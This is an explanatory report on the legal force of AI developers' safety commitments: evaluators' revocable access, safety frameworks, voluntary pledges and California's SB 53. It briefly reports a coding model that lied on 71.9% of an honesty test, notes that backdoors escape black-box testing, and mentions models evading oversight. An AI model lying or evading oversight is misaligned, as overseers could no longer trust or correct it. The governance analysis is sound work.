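# Enforceable rights and revocable access: how outsiders can hold AI developers to safety commitments and audits

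## What separates an enforceable right from access or a promise that can be withdrawn

AI developers make many promises to outsiders, meaning people or bodies they do not control. They publish safety policies, set terms of service for users, and let some researchers and testing organisations examine models before release. An outsider has an enforceable right if a court or regulator will uphold its claim against the developer's wishes. It has revocable access if the developer may lawfully withdraw that access whenever it chooses. A tester can log in and run its tests in either case, so the difference becomes visible when the developer wants to end the access.

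A host can ask a dinner guest to leave at any time, but a landlord cannot do the same to a tenant in the middle of a lease. A ticket holder's position falls between the two. In *Marrone v. Washington Jockey Club* (1913), a man with a ticket to the Bennings racetrack sued for trespass after the track kept him out by force, and he lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned in the US Supreme Court opinion, available on FindLaw, that a contract binds the person who makes it but creates no interest in the property it concerns. The man could sue for breach of contract, but he had no right to force his way in. Justia's summary of the case classes such a contract, standing alone, as a "mere revocable license". An evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests models or examines safety practices) is in much the same position when its login stops working. If it has a signed contract,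 it can sue, but it has no right to force its way back into the system.

### Claims, privileges, powers and immunities

Lawyers use the word "right" for several different things. Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American law professor, pulled them apart in 1913 by pairing each legal position with the one it implies for the other side. The extract *Hohfeld on Rights* has his full scheme of eight terms. Applied to an outsider and an AI developer, the pairs come out like this:

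| The outsider has | The developer has | In a case of model access |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | The developer must keep the access open. |
| a privilege | a "no-right" | The outsider does no wrong by using the model. |
| a power | a liability | The outsider can change the developer's legal position, for example by accepting its offer of a contract. |
| an immunity | a disability | The developer cannot cancel the outsider's position by its own act. |

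Revocable access gives an outsider a privilege that the developer has the power to end. Hohfeld used a shrimp salad to illustrate a privilege without a claim. The salad's owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they do not agree to leave him alone while he tries. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that he gets nothing does not wrong him. An account that a developer opens for a researcher as a favour works the same way.

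An enforceable right requires both a claim against the developer and an immunity that prevents the developer from ending that claim alone. If a developer promises to keep a model open to an evaluator but keeps the power to cancel the promise, the evaluator has a claim only until the developer uses that power. Even an enforceable right can end if the evaluator agrees to give it up, or if the legislature that created it repeals it.

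Hohfeld also warned against confusing legal power with physical power, or either of them with the privilege of using it. The distinction matters for AI because the developer runs the servers and can nearly always disable an account within minutes. No contract or statute removes that physical power, but legal rights affect whether the developer does wrong by using it, what it then owes, and whether a judge can order it to restore access.

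### Contracts, reliance and licences

A contract is the most familiar way to get an enforceable claim. In the United States and England, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, called consideration. This can be money or an evaluator's agreement to run certain tests or keep secrets. A court opinion in *Grounds for Enforcing Promises*, a chapter of an open-access H2O casebook, quotes the English jurist Frederick Pollock, who thought that profit mattered less than whether a party "limits his legal freedom of action in the future".

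A developer's promise to provide access "for as long as we consider appropriate" does not count. Lawyers call such a promise illusory because it sounds like a commitment but leaves the developer free to do as it likes. Adding even a short notice period usually fixes this, since the developer gives up its freedom to end access during that period. Consumer terms that a company may rewrite at will raise a similar problem.

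An outsider in the United States who gave nothing in exchange for a promise can try promissory estoppel, a doctrine that protects people who act on a promise. The usual wording is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that is not legislation but that courts often adopt. H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance* says that a promise binds if the promisor should reasonably expect it to induce action, it does induce action, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. A court may also limit the remedy "as justice requires". An evaluator that hired two people for a month of testing might therefore recover their wages but not get access to do the testing. English courts are stricter and generally accept promissory estoppel only as a defence, not as a ground for suing.

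Whether a promise is enforceable depends partly on how definite it is. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman alleged that Yahoo had promised to remove indecent profiles and then failed to do it. The federal appeals court rejected her negligence claim but, as the Harvard JOLT Digest recounts, treated the broken promise as a separate possible ground of liability, like a breach of contract. Quoting that ruling in 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California repeated that the promise must be as clear as a contractual offer and that a general monitoring policy is not enough. A developer's blog post committing to external testing looks more like a general policy, while an email that gives a named evaluator dates looks more like the promise alleged in *Barnes*.

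Someone who makes an offer can also lose the power to withdraw it when another party relies on it. In *Drennan v. Star Paving* (1958), a building contractor used a paving company's bid to prepare its own, and the paving company then refused to do the work. The Supreme Court of California held that the contractor's reliance had made the paving company's offer irrevocable.

A licence is permission to enter or use something. A bare licence, such as a dinner guest's, is one the holder has not bargained for, and the owner can end it at will. A contractual licence is one the holder has bargained for, and English law has moved well beyond the racetrack case in protecting it. In 1979 Great Yarmouth's council agreed to hire out a hall to the National Front, a far-right party, for a two-day conference, but cancelled after a new majority took control. In *Verrall v Great Yarmouth Borough Council* (1980),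 the Court of Appeal made the council honour the booking. The judges held that courts can order performance of a contractual licence where money would be an inadequate remedy, even before the licensee has moved in. The case concerned land, and it is uncertain how readily a judge would extend it to an account on a developer's servers.

### Enforcing somebody else's contract

An outsider may want to rely on a contract between two other parties, such as a developer's promise to a large customer that independent testers may examine its model. The old rule, privity of contract, allowed only the parties to sue. American law now makes an exception for intended beneficiaries, whom section 302 of the Restatement distinguishes from people who merely happen to benefit. RVCC's textbook chapter *Third-Party Rights* gives the example of an uncle who contracts with a father to support the father's child,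 which allows the child to sue the uncle.

A person whom a contract is meant to help may still have no right to enforce it. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc.* (1974), three companies had taken federal money to train and employ disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. Socoma had agreed to hire 650 people for $950,000. According to the complaint, it provided 186 jobs and wrongfully ended 139 of them. Residents who had qualified for the jobs sued, and the Supreme Court of California ruled against them four to three. The majority accepted that the government wanted to help these people, but only as a means to a public purpose. The contracts sent disputes to a government officer and limited the companies' liability to refunds, and nothing in them showed that the companies were meant to compensate residents. The court distinguished an earlier case in which twelve war veterans had recovered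 money from a builder for substandard houses, because the legislation behind that contract had provided for payments to buyers. If a developer promised a government agency that experts could test its models for the public good, the experts probably couldn't enforce that promise in California unless the contract gave them their own right to do so.

Even an intended beneficiary can lose its right if the parties change the contract early enough. The leading American rule is section 311 of the Restatement, which the Illinois Supreme Court adopted in *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997). The owners of a dealership had sold it on credit. One of the buyers later sold half his shares to Engelhaupt, who promised to take over half of what that buyer owed the former owners. Engelhaupt then paid $83,385 to a bank that had acquired the buyer's rights, and the bank treated his obligation as settled. Under an 1884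 Illinois precedent, no later deal could remove the former owners' right once Engelhaupt had made his promise. The court replaced that precedent with section 311, by then the majority view in the United States, and sent the case back.

Under section 311, the parties can cancel or alter the benefit until the beneficiary, before learning of any change, materially changes its position in justified reliance on the promise, sues on it, or assents to it at the request of one of the parties. The contract can also make the right irrevocable from the start, which is the aim of trusts and self-binding contracts. In Hohfeld's terms, the beneficiary has a claim from the beginning but gains immunity from cancellation or alteration only once the right becomes irrevocable in one of these ways.

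The UK's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, has a similar structure with different triggers. Under section 1 a third party may enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit the third party and the contract as a whole does not show that the parties intended otherwise. The contract must identify the third party by name, class or description, though the third party need not exist yet, so "any accredited evaluator" could include one founded next year. The third party then has the same remedies as a party to the contract. Under section 2 the contracting parties can no longer agree to remove or alter the right without its consent once any of the following is true:

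- the third party has communicated its assent to the promisor;
- the promisor knows that the third party has relied on the term;
- the third party has relied on the term and the promisor could reasonably have foreseen it.

Under English law, an evaluator can secure its right by sending the developer a letter of assent, which takes effect when the developer receives it. Under section 311, a letter secures the right only if the evaluator was invited to assent. Otherwise, the evaluator must rely on the promise or sue.

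Drafters can avoid section 2 in two ways. The contract can expressly let the parties change the term without the third party's consent, or it can give one party a power to make changes. The Lord Chancellor's Department points out in its explanatory notes to the Act that section 2 restricts only changes made by further agreement. If a building contract already lets one side alter the details of the work, using that clause does not vary the contract. By the same reasoning, a developer that reserves a power to "adjust the scope of access from time to time" could probably reduce access without triggering section 2.

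A statute can impose a duty on a developer that has promised nothing, and the legislature decides who may act on a breach. If the statute leaves enforcement to a regulator or public prosecutor, an outsider can complain but cannot sue the developer. If it creates a private right of action, an outsider can sue, provided they also have standing, the legal entitlement to bring that particular claim.

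### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

The label on an arrangement ("commitment", "partnership", "agreement") reveals little about its legal force. The answers to six questions reveal more.

1. **Who holds the right?** It may be a named evaluator, a class of researchers, a public body, or nobody.
2. **What does the developer owe?** "Thirty days with the release version" is something a judge can apply. "Appropriate access" invites an argument.
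3. **Can the developer change or end it?** This covers cancellation, notice clauses and any power to rewrite the terms.
4. **Who can sue, and where?** The holder of a benefit and the body that can enforce it are sometimes different, and some contracts send disputes to private arbitration instead of a court.
5. **What remedy follows?** A fine paid to the state, damages and an order to reopen the access are very different things to a tester with a deadline.
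6. **Can the holder afford to use it?** A small non-profit may have a perfect claim and no money for lawyers, or may fear losing its next invitation.

### Thirty days of access, ended on day 10

Suppose a developer promises an evaluator thirty days with a new model before release, and closes the account on day 10.

If the promise was only a blog post, the evaluator can at best argue promissory estoppel, and only in a legal system that allows it. It would have to show that the post was as definite as an offer, that it had spent money or turned down other work because of the post, and that leaving the promise unenforced would be unjust. A regulator might also be able to act. A July 2023 law-firm note, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*, argued that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could enforce the public safety commitments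 that leading AI companies had just made at the White House. But the Commission chooses its own cases, and a case about misleading the public would not give this evaluator its remaining twenty days.

An evaluator with a **revocable licence** has almost no grounds for complaint. Its ten days of testing were lawful, but the developer was entitled to stop them. English courts have given people with simple licences over land a reasonable time to leave, so the evaluator might, by analogy, ask for time to save its results.

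A **contract terminable on seven days' notice** gives the evaluator a small but firm claim. The developer could properly have given notice on day 10 and closed the account on day 17, so the evaluator can ordinarily recover for the loss of those seven days but not the thirteen after them. However, the developer must follow the notice clause. In a case reported in the Estates Gazette, the court held that letters ignoring an express notice requirement had not ended a licence, whereas a simple revocable licence would have ended after a reasonable time.

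Under a **fixed-term contract** with no early exit, closing the account is a breach and the evaluator can claim for all twenty days. But damages cover only the evaluator's own loss, and a non-profit that tests models for the public's benefit may have lost little more than some wasted salaries. Its best argument for a court order is that damages are inadequate, because the chance to find dangers before release has no market price. It would need the order within days. If the contract also lets the developer suspend access for "security reasons", the fixed term may give the evaluator much less protection than it appears to.

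Under a **statute that only a regulator enforces**, the developer has a duty it cannot cancel, but the evaluator has no legal claim of its own. The evaluator can send its logs to the regulator and ask it to act. The regulator may order the developer to reopen the account, fine the developer months later, or decide that other cases matter more.

An evaluator is in the strongest position when a statute gives it a claim of its own. It can then sue without a contract, proof of reliance or an official's permission, and the developer cannot remove the right by changing its policy. But the evaluator still has to pay for the case and win it before the release date. If the statute's only remedy is a modest sum of money, a developer in a hurry may simply pay it.

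### A firm right to shallow access

How secure an evaluator's access is is a separate matter from how much the evaluator can learn from it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but see nothing inside it. White-box access lets them see all the internals, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and the gradients (which show how changes would affect the model's behaviour), and retrain the model towards a goal they choose. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals and allows more limited retraining.

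The depth of access affects what an evaluator can find. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a black-box result depends heavily on which prompts they think of. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. Attacks that work on the model's internals have uncovered dangerous capabilities that input-output testing missed. For developers, the main risk of deeper access is that trade secrets or the model itself will leak, which helps explain why they are slow to promise it.

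The length of access also matters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, close to the thirty calendar days in the example. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, Charnock and colleagues write, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests or re-run failed ones, and often find only obvious vulnerabilities. So an evaluator that loses its account on day 10 of the thirty loses more than two-thirds of the value of its access, because the careful work would have come later.

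*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, usually under confidential, custom-written contracts, and depended on the companies' goodwill for that access and sometimes for funding. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, accepts that privileged access can support a thorough assessment, but measures independence by who controls which systems the assessors examine, what they may ask, and how much of their findings becomes public. A developer that can end access at any time has some influence over all three, even if it never does.

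Suppose one evaluator has a statutory right to thirty days of black-box queries, and another has white-box access for as long as the developer allows it. If the model has a backdoor, the second evaluator is more likely to find it, but the developer can lawfully end that evaluator's access at any time.

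## Safety frameworks and joint pledges that developers can rewrite

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Developers have also signed shorter joint pledges, usually at a government's invitation. Critics cite both when they accuse a company of breaking its word. But a company can normally change its framework without asking anyone outside, and none of the four main pledges gives an outsider a way to enforce it.

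### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) set capability thresholds, one of which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised to test for this ability whenever a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully assessed, and after six months of smaller improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

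A model over that threshold needed stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by non-state attackers. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

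OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough and how to interpret ambiguous passages in the policy. They could also propose changes, which the board approved "in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust", an external body that could not veto them. In Hohfeld's terms, Anthropic kept the power to change its promises, and no outsider had an immunity against it. All twelve frameworks in *Common Elements* provide for updates, but only nine set conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development.

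### Anthropic's policy before and after its 2026 revision

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, differs from the 2025 text in these ways:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic uses equivalent temporary measures, or withdraws the model or deletes its weights, and pauses training of equally capable models. | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors. |
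| A rival lacks comparable safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. | Anthropic keeps to its own plans, and only recommends the stricter measures to the industry. |
| Outside review | A third party checks procedure about once a year. | The yearly check continues, and outsiders must also review some risk reports. |
| Changes to the policy | The board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes them before they take effect. | The board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes them on or before the day they take effect. |

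Under the older policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

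The two remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Anthropic weighs the evidence in both situations and expects to often have too little to be sure.

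Outsiders had no enforceable rights under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so they lost none when the company rewrote it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He accepted that readers could easily think the company was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

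Later amendments have tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July it dropped its promise to show complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. It also changed the research threshold so that it does not count as crossed if AI tools are only making up for a slowdown from other causes.

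Four months later Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in a share filing of 10 November. Anthropic based the statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The nearest threshold in the 2025 policy would have required, at a minimum, security able to stop a state from stealing the weights. Version 3.4 includes security of roughly that level among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and risk reports with outside review.

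Outsiders can disagree about when a model or company has crossed a threshold, but their opinion does not trigger anything. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined Anthropic's August risk report with access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the METR researchers involved still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

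On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the initial training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He said he would extend the training delay if safety progress did not satisfy him by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay is costly, which is some evidence of sincerity, but outsiders have no enforceable right to demand such a delay or to object if Anthropic ends it early.

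### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own safeguard requirements in response to competitors. Under the April 2025 version, which *Common Elements* still listed that December, OpenAI may do so if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

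A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar clause, which applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI's conditions are stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the rival, but if the rival's safeguards are very poor, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still keep that promise. A third company with a similar clause could then compare itself to OpenAI's reduced safeguards.

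### Four joint pledges, 2023 to 2026

The White House obtained the first major joint pledge in July 2023, when seven companies signed. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues list the pledge's eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, report on their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. The pledge was to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

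The companies made these promises to the White House, which set up no system to monitor compliance. The administration said it would "continue to remind" the companies of their responsibilities. An outsider could complain to the press or to the Federal Trade Commission, but had no procedure for making the White House act.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a more specific pledge by sixteen companies, which four others later joined. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

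This duty to stop is weaker than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds and the text says that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future". Companies that change their approach must publish their reasons, so one that raises a threshold and explains why has arguably kept the pledge. The text mentions governments as recipients of information and a source of advice, but includes no complaints procedure for them or anyone else. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed and only twelve had published a framework.

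President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of controls that the two-page document calls for:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
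2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The Accord goes further than the earlier pledges by calling for a chain of supervision that reaches the board. However, Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that companies "should" adopt the four layers and that the document has no legal weight. The Accord leaves open whether the government will later turn the layers into law. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters the companies would be policing each other. A signatory could therefore criticize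 a competitor, but the Accord creates no penalty.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that six countries and ten companies had signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so even a fellow signatory would find it hard to show that a company had broken its promise.

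### Two attempts to score the promises

No court or agency checks these promises, so researchers have tried to check them using public documents. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all sixteen signatories using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company scored a point if its documents gave sufficient evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

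OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of 54%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The scores measure public evidence of compliance, so the low ones show more about how little an outsider could verify than about broken promises. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had not promised to publish proof. The scores are also now two years old, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

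Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the strength of developers' promises. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published scores for twelve frameworks in December 2025. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%.

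Every practice behind the 54% was already in some company's framework, so developers cannot easily dismiss all of them as impractical. The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary company scored 75% against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" about major decisions, including whether to pause development, and that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The scoring involves judgement and covers only what companies wrote, not what they did. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its framework.

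### Could an outsider sue?

A contract claim would probably fail at the start. An outsider who reads a framework on a website has usually given the developer nothing in exchange for its commitments, and the developer has not offered that reader a bargain. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and a "living document", which makes it harder to argue that the company meant to bind itself. Because a developer can change the text at any time, a court could also treat its promises as illusory.

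To enforce the joint pledges, an outsider would have to show that the companies had made a contract with a government and that it was meant to give outsiders rights. Neither is likely. The governments promised nothing in exchange, and after *Martinez*, a general intention to benefit the public would not be enough in California. Calling the Accord "morally binding" makes a contract less plausible. In the English case *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), the House of Lords refused to enforce a distribution agreement because the parties had written that it was not a legal one, but it did enforce individual orders that the supplier had accepted under the agreement. By analogy, an auditor hired to fulfil the Accord could enforce its own contract, but not the Accord.

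Promissory estoppel, where it is available, offers a slightly better chance. The promise "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" may be definite enough to support a claim. But a research group that hired staff to study those reports would be relying on a document that the developer had openly reserved the right to rewrite. Even a sympathetic court would be unlikely to order the developer to publish a report, let alone pause training.

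An outsider would have a stronger case if the developer repeated the promise directly to them. Anthropic states in version 3.4 of its policy that outside reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company. If Anthropic puts that sentence in a reviewer's contract, the reviewer can enforce it even after Anthropic removes it from the policy.

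Breaking a framework is also riskier for a developer than rewriting it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a rule that xAI published in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not cover models meant for coding. Because the rule was in force at the time of the release, a regulator could investigate whether xAI had misled the public. The case that it had would have been much weaker if xAI had first deleted the rule and announced the change.

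Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 added investors to the possible claimants. Investors in the United States can sue over seriously misleading statements in a share filing, and Anthropic's filing discusses its safety threshold. However, they would be suing for money lost on their shares and could not make Anthropic restore a safeguard. Some statutes now require developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but generally leave them free to revise the text.

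### Why developers want to keep promises revisable

Knowledge about AI risk changes quickly, and parts of Anthropic's first policy became outdated. It required tests every three months, but Anthropic later concluded that this schedule made its teams prioritize frequency over quality. It also set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but Anthropic later decided that the capabilities it had described did not justify the attached safeguards. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and Anthropic (2026) reports that the extra time improved the results. If an outsider had held an enforceable right to the original schedule, that harmless delay would have been a breach.

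The argument from competition is harder to assess. If a company stops and its rivals do not, the public may get the same dangerous capabilities from a less careful developer, and the company that stopped loses money and influence. Critics answer that every developer can make this argument about its rivals. Gallagher reports that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The 2026 rewrite fits that prediction, but it also fits Anthropic's account that it had hoped other developers would adopt equally strict rules and they had not.

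Rigid promises can also distort the evidence. Karnofsky, as quoted by Gallagher, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a company that tests its own models has an obvious reason to set the threshold for a positive result too high if such a result would force it to stop selling them.

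Finally, a company that cannot revise its promises may make fewer of them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. Some evidence suggests that legal force makes companies more cautious about what they promise. Shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. She argues that the law should therefore set minimum standards, since otherwise companies can choose how little to promise.

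These arguments support letting developers revise their commitments, but not necessarily alone and at once. A developer could promise ninety days' notice before weakening a safeguard, or let an independent body refuse the change, and still correct a bad test or an outdated threshold. Anthropic has accepted a limited version of this, since it needs the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers. However, its board can change the policy, including that approval rule, after only consulting the Trust.

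## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the law on published safety frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has allowed California to fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, but he relied on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws apply more broadly than SB 53, and private outsiders can sometimes use them too.

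### How SB 53 turns a framework into a duty

SB 53 classifies developers by computing power and revenue. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

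SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. The developer decides what to promise on each topic. For example, it must describe how it sets its danger thresholds, but the law does not prescribe the thresholds themselves. Once the developer adopts a rule in its framework, however, breaking that rule violates state law.

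The Act also bars frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk broadly means the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

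The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public breaks the law but does not risk a fine under that clause.

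An outsider who spots a breach can report it but cannot take the developer to court under the Act. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project could publish its accusation and send it to the Attorney General, but it had no right to a ruling on it.

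A developer can still rewrite its framework at any time, without approval or advance notice. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a framework gives outside testers three weeks with every new model, and a launch is running late. The developer could cut the period to one week, release the model, and publish its reasons almost a month later. The Act does not specify whether the old promise binds the developer until then, so a cautious company would publish first. In Hohfeld's terms, the state has a claim that the developer will follow its current framework, but no immunity against a change to it.

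### The employees who can sue

SB 53 gives one group of people a private right to sue, namely employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior, or use a contract or company policy to stop them from reporting. These protections apply when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

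The procedure favours the employee, who must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order, such as one stopping a dismissal, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the rules. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, which makes it easier to afford to sue.

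SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation for whistleblowing. The developer cannot remove this protection by changing its policies, so it is more secure than anything the law gives an outsider. But it does not cover going to the press or let employees enforce the developer's safety framework. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. An outside evaluator is not normally the developer's employee, and probably gets no protection from SB 53's whistleblower provision.

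### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had criticised the original for lacking "adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act closer to SB 53.

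New York will require large developers to publish frameworks and adhere to them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for later ones. The main difference is that New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. No California agency has comparable power over what a framework must contain. New York may therefore be able to demand more detail from developers without passing another law.

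### The Hugging Face break-in and the state's suit

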